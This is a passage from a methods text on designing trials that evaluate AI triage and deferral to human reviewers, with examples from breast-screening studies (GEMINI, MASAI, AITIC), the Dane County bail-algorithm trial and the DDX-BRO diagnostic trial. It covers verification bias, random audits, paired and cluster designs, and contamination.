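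In medicine the same problem leads to **verification bias**. A woman whom the radiologists recall has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy within weeks. For a woman with a normal result, the only check is whether a cancer appears before her next screening (an interval cancer). Checking the two results in different ways is called differential verification, and the second check is much slower and less complete. The British programme screens women every three years, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* appeared before that follow-up had finished, so the GEMINI investigators could not calculate what share of all cancers the readers or the AI had found.

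The bias usually makes whoever cleared the case look more accurate than they are. If the AI clears 30,000 scans, 20 of them with cancer, and only 4 of those cancers are found within a year, the AI seems to miss 1 cancer per 7,500 scans when it really misses 1 per 1,500.

### Deferral in terms of potential outcomes

Palomba and colleagues model deferring a case to a person as the treatment in a causal study. The treatment *G* is 1 if the human answers and 0 if the AI answers, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. Each case has two potential outcomes. *T*(1) is 1 if the human's answer *h*(*x*) matches the truth *y*, and *T*(0) is 1 if the AI's answer *f*(*x*) does. The effect of deferring one case is *T*(1) − *T*(0), which is +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the AI is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

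Running the AI on a deferred case usually costs almost nothing. If the AI's outputs exist for every case, both answers are available for the deferred ones, and the average effect of deferring them is

τ = Pr(*h*(*X*) = *Y* | *G* = 1) − Pr(*f*(*X*) = *Y* | *G* = 1).

Suppose an online platform's AI checks 10,000 posts for hate speech and defers 1,000 to human moderators. The moderators judge 850 correctly, and the AI would have judged 700 correctly, so τ is 0.15. Overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 percentage points, because the overall gain is τ multiplied by the share of posts deferred. Developers usually report the overall gain, which depends on both how much the moderators help and how often the AI defers to them.

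Palomba and colleagues calculated τ for several stored datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, deferring a tenth of cases raised accuracy on those cases by almost 30 percentage points. On galaxy images, deferring more than about 30% of cases made the answers on those cases worse. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy by up to 26 points for men, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that deferral helped men but not women. That conclusion is too strong because they did not compare the two effects directly.

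The reverse question is what people would have done with the cases that the AI handled. That effect is

Pr(*h*(*X*) = *Y* | *G* = 0) − Pr(*f*(*X*) = *Y* | *G* = 0),

and there are no data for the first term, because no person judged those cases. The moderators' 85% accuracy on deferred posts is no substitute. The rule deferred those posts because it expected people to do better than the AI on them, so they are unlike the rest. If the truth is available, the AI's own errors at least limit the possible benefit: when the AI is right on 95% of the cases it handles, human review could add at most 5 percentage points. A hospital that is moving from all-human reading to partial automation needs an answer to exactly this question. Palomba and colleagues can offer it only an estimate for cases close to the threshold, using a regression discontinuity design.

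Both formulas also require the truth *Y* for every case they include. A developer's test set contains *Y*, but a live screening service lacks *Y* for women who were not recalled.

### What randomising the AI's advice can identify

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can partly make up for this missing information by randomising whether the person deciding each case sees the AI's recommendation. Their example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score an arrestee's risks, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge then either requires cash bail or accepts a "signature bond", which needs no deposit.

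A judge can make a visible error, by releasing on a signature bond someone who then commits a crime, or an invisible one, by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The table gives invented results for 1,000 arrestees in each arm.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 140 | 140 |
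| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment should give each group about the same number of people, *N*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge needlessly required cash bail from *N* − 560 of them when deciding alone and from *N* − 580 when given advice. *N* is unknown but cancels in the subtraction, so the advice prevented 20 needless bail decisions per 1,000. Visible errors (mistaken releases) stayed the same, so the total error rate fell by 2 percentage points, even though neither group's error rate is known. If a needless bail decision is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the analysts multiply the change in needless bail decisions by ℓ before adding it to the change in mistaken releases.

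The same argument applies to cancer screening with the roles reversed, since doctors find out whether a woman has cancer only if they recall her. If two arms of 100,000 women have the same number of cancers on average, and screening finds 500 in one arm and 525 in the other, then it misses about 25 fewer in the second, whatever the total. Researchers can therefore compare detection rates in a randomised trial without knowing which women had an undetected cancer.

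The method assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. An arrestee who hears that a computer rated him dangerous might behave differently, which would break this assumption. The method also assumes no interference between cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make that more credible.

#### Bounds on the AI alone

No arm of the trial let the AI decide, so the trial can give only a range for the difference between the AI's error rate and the judge's. When the judge and the AI agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference. When the judge releases someone for whom the AI recommended cash bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. The uncertainty comes from people for whom the AI recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. They were 7.4% of the cases in which the judge saw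 the recommendation, and each could count for or against the AI, so the range is at most about 15 percentage points wide. It narrows as the judge and the AI agree more often.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to an AI that was not part of the trial if they can compute its recommendation for every case.

In Dane County, seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone would have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did, as would Llama 3, a now well-outdated language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues added later. Which decision-maker is preferable depends partly on how heavily each type of error is weighted. When the outcome is failure to appear in court, the data clearly support preferring the judge to the algorithm only if needless bail is weighted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a mistaken release.

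Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the data to find a rule for when to show the recommendation. The best rule showed it only for a small group with high risk scores and reduced the estimated error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. They call this improvement relatively small, and they estimated it from the same trial they used to find the rule.

All of this depends on a person deciding every case in both arms. When the AI clears cases alone, investigators need to collect extra data and have to plan for that before the trial starts.

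### Silent scoring in both arms

In a trial of the invented service, silent scoring would work as follows.

1. The AI scores every scan before anyone reads it, using the same version and threshold in both arms.
2. The software stores the score and the allocation rule's choice. In the static arm, nobody sees or uses that choice.
3. Radiologists read the scans under the arrangement for their arm.
4. Analysts compare the low-review cases in one arm with the low-review cases in the other, and do the same for the high-review cases.

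The comparison is valid because the score depends only on the scan, which is not affected by the arm a woman is assigned to. The static arm shows how often two radiologists recall women whose scans the AI would have cleared or sent to one reader. This answers the reverse question on average, though not for any individual woman.

Without scores in the static arm, analysts could only compare the low-review cases with everyone in that arm. This comparison would be useless in the invented service, where cancer is six times as common among all cases as among the low-review cases. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the MASAI investigators randomised 105,915 women to AI triage or to double reading without AI. To compare low-scoring women between those arms, investigators need to run the AI on the control group's mammograms too.

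#### How much enrolment it saves

If the arms differ only in a share *p* of cases, and the effect in those cases is δ, the average effect over all cases is *p*δ. The number of cases a trial needs is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of this average effect.

- If the analysts use all cases, enrolment is proportional to 1/(*p*²δ²).
- If they use only the share *p*, they need a number of those cases proportional to 1/δ². To get them, they have to enrol 1/*p* times as many people, or 1/(*p*δ²).

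Dividing the first result by the second gives 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.6, a trial that would have needed 100,000 women needs 60,000. If the arms treat only 5% of cases differently, the trial needs a twentieth as many participants.

This calculation assumes that the outcome varies as much among the low-review cases as among all cases. Cancer detection varies much less among the low-review cases because so few of them are cancers, so the saving in the invented service would be closer to a factor of ten. Most of the random variation in that service comes from the 540 cancers in the high-review group, which are read the same way in both arms.

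The invented service's non-inferiority margin is also too loose for the low-review cases. It allows almost 50 extra missed cancers a year, but the low-review group contains only 60 cancers, so reduced review could miss most of them and still satisfy the overall margin in a large enough trial. A separate margin for the low-review cases would prevent this.

#### Testing whether the other cases really stay the same

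The saving disappears if the new workflow also changes how radiologists read the high-review cases. With 60,000 fewer readings to do, they might spend longer on each suspicious scan and find more cancers, or they might recall more women. An analysis of the low-review cases alone would miss both effects.

With silent scoring, the analysts can test this by comparing detection, recall and reading time for the high-review cases in each arm. They should set in advance how small a difference would be negligible. The decision whether to adopt the workflow should still rest on the analysis of all cases, because that analysis includes any effect on the high-review cases. The analysis of low-review cases gives a more precise estimate of the effect of removing a reader.

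Rules that respond to workload need more care because they choose according to the current queue, and the queue in the static arm is not the one that the adaptive workflow would have produced. Investigators can store the AI's score for each case, but they would have to simulate the queue to work out what the rule would have chosen in the static arm.

Withholding the AI's result can also harm patients, for example when the stored score strongly suggests cancer but both radiologists in the static arm call the scan normal. The GEMINI study hid the AI's result until the radiologists had recorded their routine decision, then released it if the AI recommended recall and the radiologists did not. Among 10,889 women, this happened 1,345 times. A further human review led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, on top of the 106 cancers found by routine reading. The AI could not influence the routine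 decisions, and the extra tests showed whether some of the women whom the radiologists had not recalled had cancer. In a randomised trial, however, releasing the results this way would add an AI safety check to the static arm, so the investigators would have to count cancers found by the check separately.

### Random audit of automated cases

For example, a platform's AI might clear 30,000 reported posts a month without human review. The platform's software could pick 1,500 of them (5%) at random and mix them into the moderators' ordinary queue, so that the moderators do not know the AI has already cleared them. If the moderators find 6 posts that should have been removed, the estimated miss rate is 6/1,500, or 0.4%, which implies about 120 misses among the 30,000.

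The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 6 posts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.15% to 0.87%, or 44 to about 260 misses. (The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 24 to 216, but it is unreliable with so few events.) If the platform audited 6,000 posts and found 24 misses, the estimate would still be 120, but the interval would shrink to roughly 80 to 180. If it audited 1,500 posts and found no misses, the true number could still be as high as 60.

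This works only if the posts are a random sample. Moderators would find more misses per hour by checking posts that looked doubtful or that users had complained about, but nobody could scale those results up to the other 28,500.

The platform can still check doubtful posts more often if it selects posts with known probabilities. For example, it could audit 10% of the 10,000 posts nearest the threshold and 2.5% of the other 20,000, which again makes 1,500 reviews. Each miss found in the first group counts as 10, and each miss found in the second counts as 40. If the moderators find 5 misses in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimated total is 90 misses. This design gives a good estimate near the threshold, but happening to find one more miss among the other posts adds 40 to the total.

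A random audit also fills the gap that Palomba and colleagues leave. Each audited post has both an AI answer and a human answer, and because the audited posts are a random sample, their average difference estimates the average for all the automated posts. Palomba and colleagues dismiss an earlier method as impractical for deferring systems because it needs the choice of who decides to be partly random. A 5% audit introduces that randomness and requires 1,500 reviews.

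An audit shows what the other decision-maker would have decided more reliably than it shows what the correct decision was. On a content platform, the moderators' judgement is more or less the standard for what should be removed. But in cancer screening, an audit finds only the tumours that the auditing radiologist can see, so its count is a minimum.

If moderators audit the posts before the AI's decisions take effect, they can correct its mistakes, but the audit is then part of the workflow and the comparison should include its cost. Investigators can also use audit results to decide whether to stop a trial.

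### Paired designs and the AITIC trial

A paired design applies both workflows to every case, so each case is its own control. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues used this design in the AITIC trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software cleared low-risk scans with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

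OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software, Transpara 1.7, scored each scan from 1 to 10. It cleared the 19,917 scans with scores of 7 or less, and 11,384 scans went to the radiologists.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
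| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy used 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), but it also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). The non-inferiority margin was a relative difference of 5%. The whole interval for recall lies above it, so the strategy did not meet the criterion for non-inferiority on recall. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it did, but the trial's abstract is clear that it did not. The strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

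Pairing made this result much more precise. Both strategies found the same 174 cancers, which don't affect the difference between them. The standard strategy alone found another 24, and the AI strategy alone found another 54. The random error in the difference of 30 comes only from these 78 cancers, which gives an interval from about 13 to 47 extra cancers. If each strategy had been tested on a separate group of 31,301 women and had kept its detection rate, the random error would come from all 426 detections, and the interval would run from about −10 to 70. A trial with separate groups would need more than five times as many women in each group to be as precise.

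#### What the paired results show about allocation

AITIC's two strategies differ in AI support as well as in allocation, but the paired data partly separate these two differences. According to OncoDaily, 11 of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found were in scans that the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in scans that two radiologists read with AI support and did not recall.

Clearing a scan cannot detect a cancer, so all 54 extra detections came from the readings with AI support. Standard reading found 198 cancers. Clearing the low-risk scans lost 11 of these, while AI support for the other scans gained 54 and lost 13, which more than made up for that loss and brought the total to 228. The allocation saved almost 40,000 readings but missed about 6% of the cancers that standard reading found. It could have missed more than that, because two radiologists with AI support might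 have found further cancers in the cleared scans. A hospital that already gives its radiologists AI support should give more weight to the cancers lost through allocation than to the overall gain of 30.

#### Finding cancers in scans that the AI cleared

The investigators found those 11 cancers only because two radiologists also read every cleared scan under the standard strategy. If the radiologists also called the scan normal, the woman had no further tests, and any cancer went undetected. The rate of 11 in 19,917, or 0.55 per 1,000, is therefore a minimum.

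In a paired trial, where both strategies assess every woman, waiting for interval cancers would reveal some of the missed cancers, but it would not show which strategy is better. If either strategy finds a cancer, the woman is treated, so that cancer cannot appear later as an interval cancer. The only cancers that can are those both strategies missed, and these count as misses for both. A trial can compare the strategies' interval cancers if it assigns each woman to only one strategy.

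When a hospital adopts the AI strategy, it stops the parallel double reading, which was its only routine source of information about cleared scans. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues consider additional quality checks necessary in that situation, including continuous surveillance of the AI's performance. A small random audit would not be enough. At AITIC's rate, auditing 5% of the cleared scans would add about 1,000 cases and probably find one cancer or none. To expect to find six, the hospital would have to audit more than half of the cleared scans, which would use up much of the workload saving. Most of the information about such rare misses would have to come from interval cancers in the registry, years later.

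#### What pairing hides about the readers

*Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the registry entry as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes an unblinded trial with a single group of women, in which all cases were double-read both with and without the software. The service therefore did the readings for both strategies, 85,370 in total instead of the usual 62,602. The reported 63.6% reduction is how much the AI strategy would have reduced the number of readings if used alone, and no radiologist in the trial worked for months with so few scans to read.

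A radiologist reading a scan with AI support could also know that two colleagues would read it without AI, and one reading without AI could know that the software would check it too. Pairing cannot show whether knowing about the extra check made radiologists less careful, because every woman in the trial had one, which leaves no group without it for comparison.

Simulated workflows leave out even more. GEMINI ran the AI in the background and used its stored outputs to compare 17 workflows on the same women. In one of them, the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever the AI and the first radiologist both classified the scan as normal. This workflow would have reduced the workload by 37% and found every cancer that routine reading found. But the radiologists had read those scans under ordinary double reading, and GEMINI acknowledges that its simulations assume that a change in workload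 does not affect how well people read. Testing that assumption requires comparing radiologists who work under the adaptive workflow with radiologists who do not.

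## What to randomise: cases, decision-makers, days or sites

Investigators comparing how radiologists work under an adaptive workflow and under fixed oversight must decide whether to randomise single scans, radiologists, clinic days or whole hospitals. If they randomise small units, the two arrangements run side by side and can affect each other. Large units keep the arrangements apart but require many more patients.

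### The cost of large units

The design effect is the factor by which the similarity of patients within a cluster multiplies the number of patients a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of outcome variation that lies between clusters. Suppose that a trial would need 10,000 patients if it randomised them one by one, and that ρ is 0.01.

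| Unit | Patients per unit | Design effect | Patients needed | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clinic day | 50 | 1.49 | 14,900 | 298 |
| Hospital | 5,000 | about 51 | about 510,000 | 102 |

A hospital with 5,000 patients provides about as much information as 98 independent patients, and further recruitment can never raise that above 1/ρ, or 100. If a trial that randomises hospitals lacks precision, it therefore needs more hospitals, because recruiting for longer at the existing ones barely helps.

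The value of ρ also depends on the unit randomised. If investigators randomise clinic days within each hospital, both arms include every hospital, so lasting differences between hospitals cancel out. Only the extra similarity of patients seen on the same day then contributes to ρ, and this is often small.

### The cost of small units

Contamination occurs when cases in one arm get part of the other arm's treatment. If it removes a share *c* of the true effect, a trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many patients to detect the remaining effect. In the example, contamination of 18% would therefore increase the number of patients needed about as much as randomising clinic days does, and it would have to reach 86% to increase it as much as randomising hospitals does.

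This comparison understates the harm, because extra patients make an estimate more precise without removing its bias. The bias is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. If the adaptive workflow really detects 0.8 fewer cancers per 1,000 scans than fixed oversight, the margin is 0.5, and contamination halves the difference, a large enough trial would show a loss of 0.4 and lead researchers to wrongly accept the workflow.

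Randomising single scans would also change the mix of scans that radiologists read. In the invented service, the fuller-review list contains 13.5 cancers per 1,000 scans under the adaptive workflow, and the ordinary list contains 6 per 1,000 under the static baseline. If half of all scans went to each arm and radiologists read all the two-reader scans from one list, that list would contain 8.1 cancers per 1,000, a rate that neither workflow would produce on its own.

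### Randomising cases within one judge: Dane County

The Dane County bail trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), randomised single cases. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the arrestee's risk scores, the recommendation and the supporting history, while in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without it. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

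In the preliminary data, the judge accepted a signature bond in 705 of 948 cases with the printout and 705 of 943 without it. Despite these similar totals, the printout did change some decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it. The county's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), also found that bail types and amounts varied less when the printout was available.

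*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for all 30 months of randomisation. Decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Outcomes did not change. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

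The same judge decided the preliminary cases in both groups, about seven a day, and about half came with a printout of the score. Raji and Liu argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who wants to stay consistent might ignore the score even when it is available, or might learn patterns from it and apply them to cases without a score. Either reaction makes the two groups more alike. The trial then measures the effect of showing the score in half of cases, but a county that adopted the score would show it in every case.

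### Three models of how a judge responds

Raji and Liu model a judge who has a default decision for every case. When the algorithm recommends a different decision, the judge follows the recommendation with a certain probability, called responsiveness. In each model, responsiveness starts at a baseline *b* and changes with the judge's earlier cases. In the simplest model, the change is proportional, with strength *a*.

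1. In the treatment exposure model, responsiveness is *b* plus *a* times the share of earlier cases that came with a score. A judge who sees the score often builds it into her routine.
2. In the capacity constraint model, it is *b* minus *a* times the share of earlier cases that came with a high-risk alert. A judge who gets more alerts than she can act on starts to disregard them.
3. In the low trust model, it is *b* minus *a* times the share of earlier cases in which she saw the algorithm make a mistake.

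Suppose the algorithm would require cash bail from 20 percentage points more arrestees than the judge would. Showing her the score then raises her cash bail rate by 20 points multiplied by her responsiveness. The table uses *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.4, with alerts in half of the scored cases and visible mistakes in a quarter.

| Model | Responsiveness when half of cases have a score | Responsiveness when all do | Effect measured by randomising cases | Effect of full adoption |
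|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | 0.70 | 0.90 | 14 points | 18 points |
| Capacity constraint | 0.40 | 0.30 | 8 points | 6 points |
| Low trust | 0.45 | 0.40 | 9 points | 8 points |

Randomising cases underestimates the effect in the first model and overestimates it in the other two. More than one of these reactions may occur at once, so investigators cannot know in advance which way the result is biased. The direction of the capacity reaction is itself uncertain, because Raji and Liu also cite research in which overloaded people relied on algorithms more. They acknowledge that the low trust model fits bail poorly, since the judge does not learn whether a prediction was right before hearing the next case.

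Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the problem they describe, because it shuffles the order of the cases but leaves the share with a score at about half, and in their models the problem depends mainly on that share. The objection is sound, because an experiment that always shows the score in half of cases provides little information about showing it in all of them. Chance variation between days provides some. On days when more cases had a printout, the judge followed the recommendation more often in the cases that had one (a correlation of 0.26). This fits the exposure model, but with so few cases a day it is weak evidence, and Raji and Liu call it far from conclusive.

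#### Re-simulating the trial

Raji and Liu reassigned the Dane County cases to two or three simulated judges to see how much these reactions could matter. By default, each simulated judge made the same decision as the real judge, and the models determined when a simulated judge followed the recommendation instead.

When one of two judges handled all the cases with a score and the other handled the rest, the estimated effect on decisions was larger than when they split the scored cases equally. The estimate for non-white women changed by a factor of up to ten, while the estimate for white men barely changed. The data include only 154 non-white women, so the tenfold change is probably a poor guide to the size of the problem in general. Less accurate recommendations reduced the measured effect. For the capacity model, more frequent alerts lowered the measured effect according to the main text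 but raised it according to the appendix, so this result is unusable until someone resolves the contradiction.

The simulation cannot show that judges behave in any of these ways, because Raji and Liu programmed the behaviour into it. The defaults are also doubtful, since the real judge had already seen the score in half of the cases. Raji and Liu describe the exercise as an illustration of their model and report only changes from the original estimate.

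A different design would probably not have overturned the trial's main finding. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the score changed the decision for 13% of people, as it did among those who scored 5, new crime would change by about 0.65 percentage points. If the score changed twice as many of the judge's decisions, new crime would still change by only 1.3 points. Randomising cases may have hidden part of the effect on decisions, but the small share of arrestees whose behaviour depends on the bail decision is a simpler explanation for the lack of effect on crime.

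Raji and Liu recommend two-level randomisation, which economists have used in labour-market trials. Investigators first randomly assign each decision-maker a share of cases that will get the tool, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly select which of their cases get it. Comparing the groups shows how decision-makers' behaviour changes with exposure to the tool. Raji and Liu's worked example has two identical judges, but real judges differ, so a real trial would need many.

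### When both arms share the same reviewers

An adaptive workflow is meant to save human time. If the same reviewers serve both arms of a trial, time saved in the adaptive arm also speeds up the static arm, a problem that trials of AI advice mostly avoid.

Suppose 9 cases arrive an hour, and a review desk can complete 10 an hour on average. Under the static baseline, every case goes to the desk. Under the adaptive workflow, the AI settles a third immediately and the other 6 an hour go to the desk. If cases arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, a case sent to the desk takes an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours from arrival to decision. The trial randomises individual cases, half to each arm, so 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 cases an hour join the shared queue.

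| | Static baseline everywhere | Adaptive workflow everywhere | Static arm of the trial | Adaptive arm of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching the desk per hour | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average time for a reviewed case | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Average time for all cases | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 16 minutes |

Adopting the workflow everywhere would save 50 minutes per case, but the trial measures a saving of only 8 because the two arms share a queue. The adaptive arm shortens the queue, which makes the static arm much faster than a real static service. The static arm lengthens it, which makes the adaptive arm slower than it would be under full adoption. A rule that added work, for example by sending more cases to arbitration, would slow both arms, so the trial would also understate its harm.

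The error depends on how busy the reviewers are. If the desk could complete 20 cases an hour, the true saving would be 2.6 minutes and the trial would measure 1.6, a difference few managers would care about.

Giving each arm its own reviewers does not fully solve the problem. If the investigators split the desk into two halves that each complete 5 cases an hour, reviewed cases take 2 hours in the static arm and 30 minutes in the adaptive arm. Two small queues are slower than one large one, so the measured saving doubles to 100 minutes. Running one arrangement at a time across the whole desk measures the saving correctly.

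Staffing is part of the treatment too. Raji and Liu summarise work by Justin Boutilier and colleagues on trials in which people with limited time deliver a service, where the size of the effect depends on how many providers the investigators recruit and how they assign the treatment. In the example, if a manager responded to the adaptive workflow by cutting capacity from 10 reviews an hour to 7, a reviewed case would again take 60 minutes. The protocol therefore needs to state how many reviewers each arm has and what they do with the time saved.

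#### Shared fatigue

Sharing reviewers can also equalise accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' fatigue model, a person's fatigue grows only with the cases they handle and disappears overnight. On the example curve described earlier, where accuracy peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, a reviewer with a session length of 200 cases is about 95% accurate after 60 cases, 81% after 80 and 72% after 100.

In a simulation of fatigue, reviewers who handle 60 cases a day under the adaptive workflow end the day 23 percentage points more accurate than those who handle 100 under the static baseline. A reviewer who handles a mixture of cases from both arms might do 80 a day and finish at 81% accuracy in each, so the trial would measure no difference. Real reviewers may tire more slowly than simulated ones, but the problem arises whenever performance depends on a person's total workload, because that total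 affects their work in both arms.

### Randomising clinicians, days or shifts

If investigators randomise clinicians, each clinician works under one arrangement throughout the trial. She can form habits that suit it, and her cases don't show her how the other arm works. This removes the problem that Raji and Liu describe, but the queue is still shared.

Randomising clinicians reduces precision, because they differ in skill and each one handles many cases. If 40 radiologists each handle 2,500 scans and the intracluster correlation ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 26, and the 100,000 scans provide as much information as about 3,850 independent ones. The hospital must also distribute scans among radiologists without regard to difficulty, and double reading needs two radiologists from the same arm.

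Randomising days, as EDITH does, lets the same staff work in both arms, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. If the queue clears overnight, time saved on an adaptive day does not shorten the queue on a fixed-oversight day, and each day's fatigue builds up under only one arrangement. Randomising shifts works the same way if no shift leaves a backlog for the next.

Investigators should draw the days at random, because Monday's patients may differ consistently from Friday's. They should also conceal the schedule until patients have booked, or staff could move a patient who worried them to a day with two readers. Dane County's numbering could have failed in the same way if anyone who influenced the charges had known the next number.

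Randomising days suits effects that appear within a day. Slower changes such as habituation need longer periods, because people who switch workflows from day to day do not have time to settle into either one. A radiologist who works under the adaptive workflow on half her days has only half the exposure she would have after full adoption.

### Switchback designs

In a switchback design, a whole service switches between the two arrangements in randomly ordered periods. The design needs only one site, and both arms get the full pool of reviewers, which makes it attractive for testing rules that respond to workload.

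The main threat is carry-over, where one period affects the next. In the queue example, the desk holds about 9 cases on average under the static baseline and 1.5 under the adaptive workflow. After a switch to the adaptive workflow, the desk clears 4 more cases an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts about two hours. After a switch back to the static baseline, the desk clears cases only slightly faster than they arrive, and the queue takes roughly a day of continuous running to approach its usual length. Switching every few hours would therefore make the static baseline look faster than it is.

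Investigators can use longer periods or discard the start of each one. Discarding two hours removes a quarter of an eight-hour period but very little of a week. But longer periods leave fewer of them in the trial, and the number of periods largely determines how precise the result is. A one-year trial has 52 weekly periods, which is a small sample even if the service handles 100,000 cases.

### Cluster crossover and the DDX-BRO trial

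A cluster crossover trial alternates the arrangements at several sites, with different sites following different sequences. Each site acts as its own control, so lasting differences between sites cancel out, and an event that affects every site, such as a flu season, falls on both arms. With two periods, the design effect becomes

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η,

where *m* is now the number of patients per site in each period, and η is the correlation between patients at the same site in different periods. Suppose that the hospitals with 5,000 patients each spend half of the trial in each arm, that ρ is 0.01 and that η is 0.008. The design effect falls from 51 to 6, and the trial needs 12 hospitals instead of 102. If η equalled ρ, clustering would cost nothing.

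*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports DDX-BRO, which used this design in four Swiss emergency departments to test Isabel Pro, software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. The researchers randomised departments because installing the system and training staff affect a whole site. Each department followed one of two sequences of six alternating periods, with and without the software. The patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or non-specific symptoms.

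The primary outcome was a sign of possible diagnostic error within 14 days: unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis, unexpected intensive care or death. It occurred in 100 of 559 patients (18%) with the software and 119 of 645 (18%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.30. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a fall from 12% to 7%, an odds ratio of about 0.55. The interval excludes an effect that large, but a small benefit or harm remains possible.

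Hautz and colleagues planned to recruit 1,184 patients, based on an intracluster correlation between 0.01 and 0.05. A standard calculation for individually randomised patients gives almost the same number, about 1,190 after allowing for 10% loss to follow-up. Clustering made so little difference because they assumed that patients from one department are equally alike whether or not they arrive in the same period (η = ρ). This is optimistic, since staff and seasonal illnesses change between periods. With about 50 patients per department in each period, a correlation of 0.05 within periods and 0.04 between them would raise the required number by almost half.

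Contamination was modest. Doctors did not use the software for 40 patients in the intervention periods, and they reported using a different system for 20 patients in the control periods. These patients were too few to mask a large effect, and an analysis without them supported the main result. The trial could not rule out subtler contamination, in which doctors who had used the software kept considering more diagnoses after it was switched off.

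The small number of sites is a greater weakness. The investigators drew one large and one small department for each sequence, so there were only four possible allocations. Randomisation therefore offered little protection against an unusual event at one department during one period. The nurses who recruited patients knew which period was running, which could also have made the two groups differ.

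In DDX-BRO, a resident and a consultant discussed every patient in every period, so both arms had the same human review and the software only added advice. The trial therefore did not test adaptive allocation, but another trial could alternate an allocation rule with a static baseline in the same way, especially where the outcome is known within days.

### Choosing the unit

| Unit | When it is the right choice |
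|---|---|
| Single cases | Decision-makers cannot tell which arm a case is in, or different people work in each arm, and reviewers have ample spare capacity |
| Clinicians | Dozens of clinicians take part, they rarely share cases or queues, and the investigators want to know how people adapt |
| Days or shifts | Queues clear between units, and staff can change procedure without carrying habits over |
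| Alternating periods at one site | Only one site is available, reviewers are busy, and carry-over fades quickly compared with the length of a period |
| Cluster crossover | A few sites are available, each can withdraw the workflow cleanly, and patients at a site stay similar over time |
| Whole sites | The workflow changes staffing, training or skill in lasting ways, and dozens of sites can take part |

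The right unit to randomise can differ between outcomes in the same trial. For cancers found at screening, the invented service could randomise clinic days, because each scan is read under one arrangement. Waiting time for a biopsy needs a larger unit. Women screened on adaptive and fixed days join the same biopsy queue, so radiologist time saved on adaptive days would shorten the wait for everyone. Only a comparison between hospitals or between long periods would measure that benefit.

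## Outcomes, margins and sample size in parallel-group trials

In a parallel-group trial, each patient, clinician or hospital stays in one arm throughout. Such a trial in the invented service would have to show that the adaptive workflow saves a useful amount of radiologists' time and does not miss many more cancers than the static baseline. Investigators usually test the saving for superiority and the safety for non-inferiority, because nobody expects removing 60,000 second readings to improve detection by itself.

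### Testing safety and workload together

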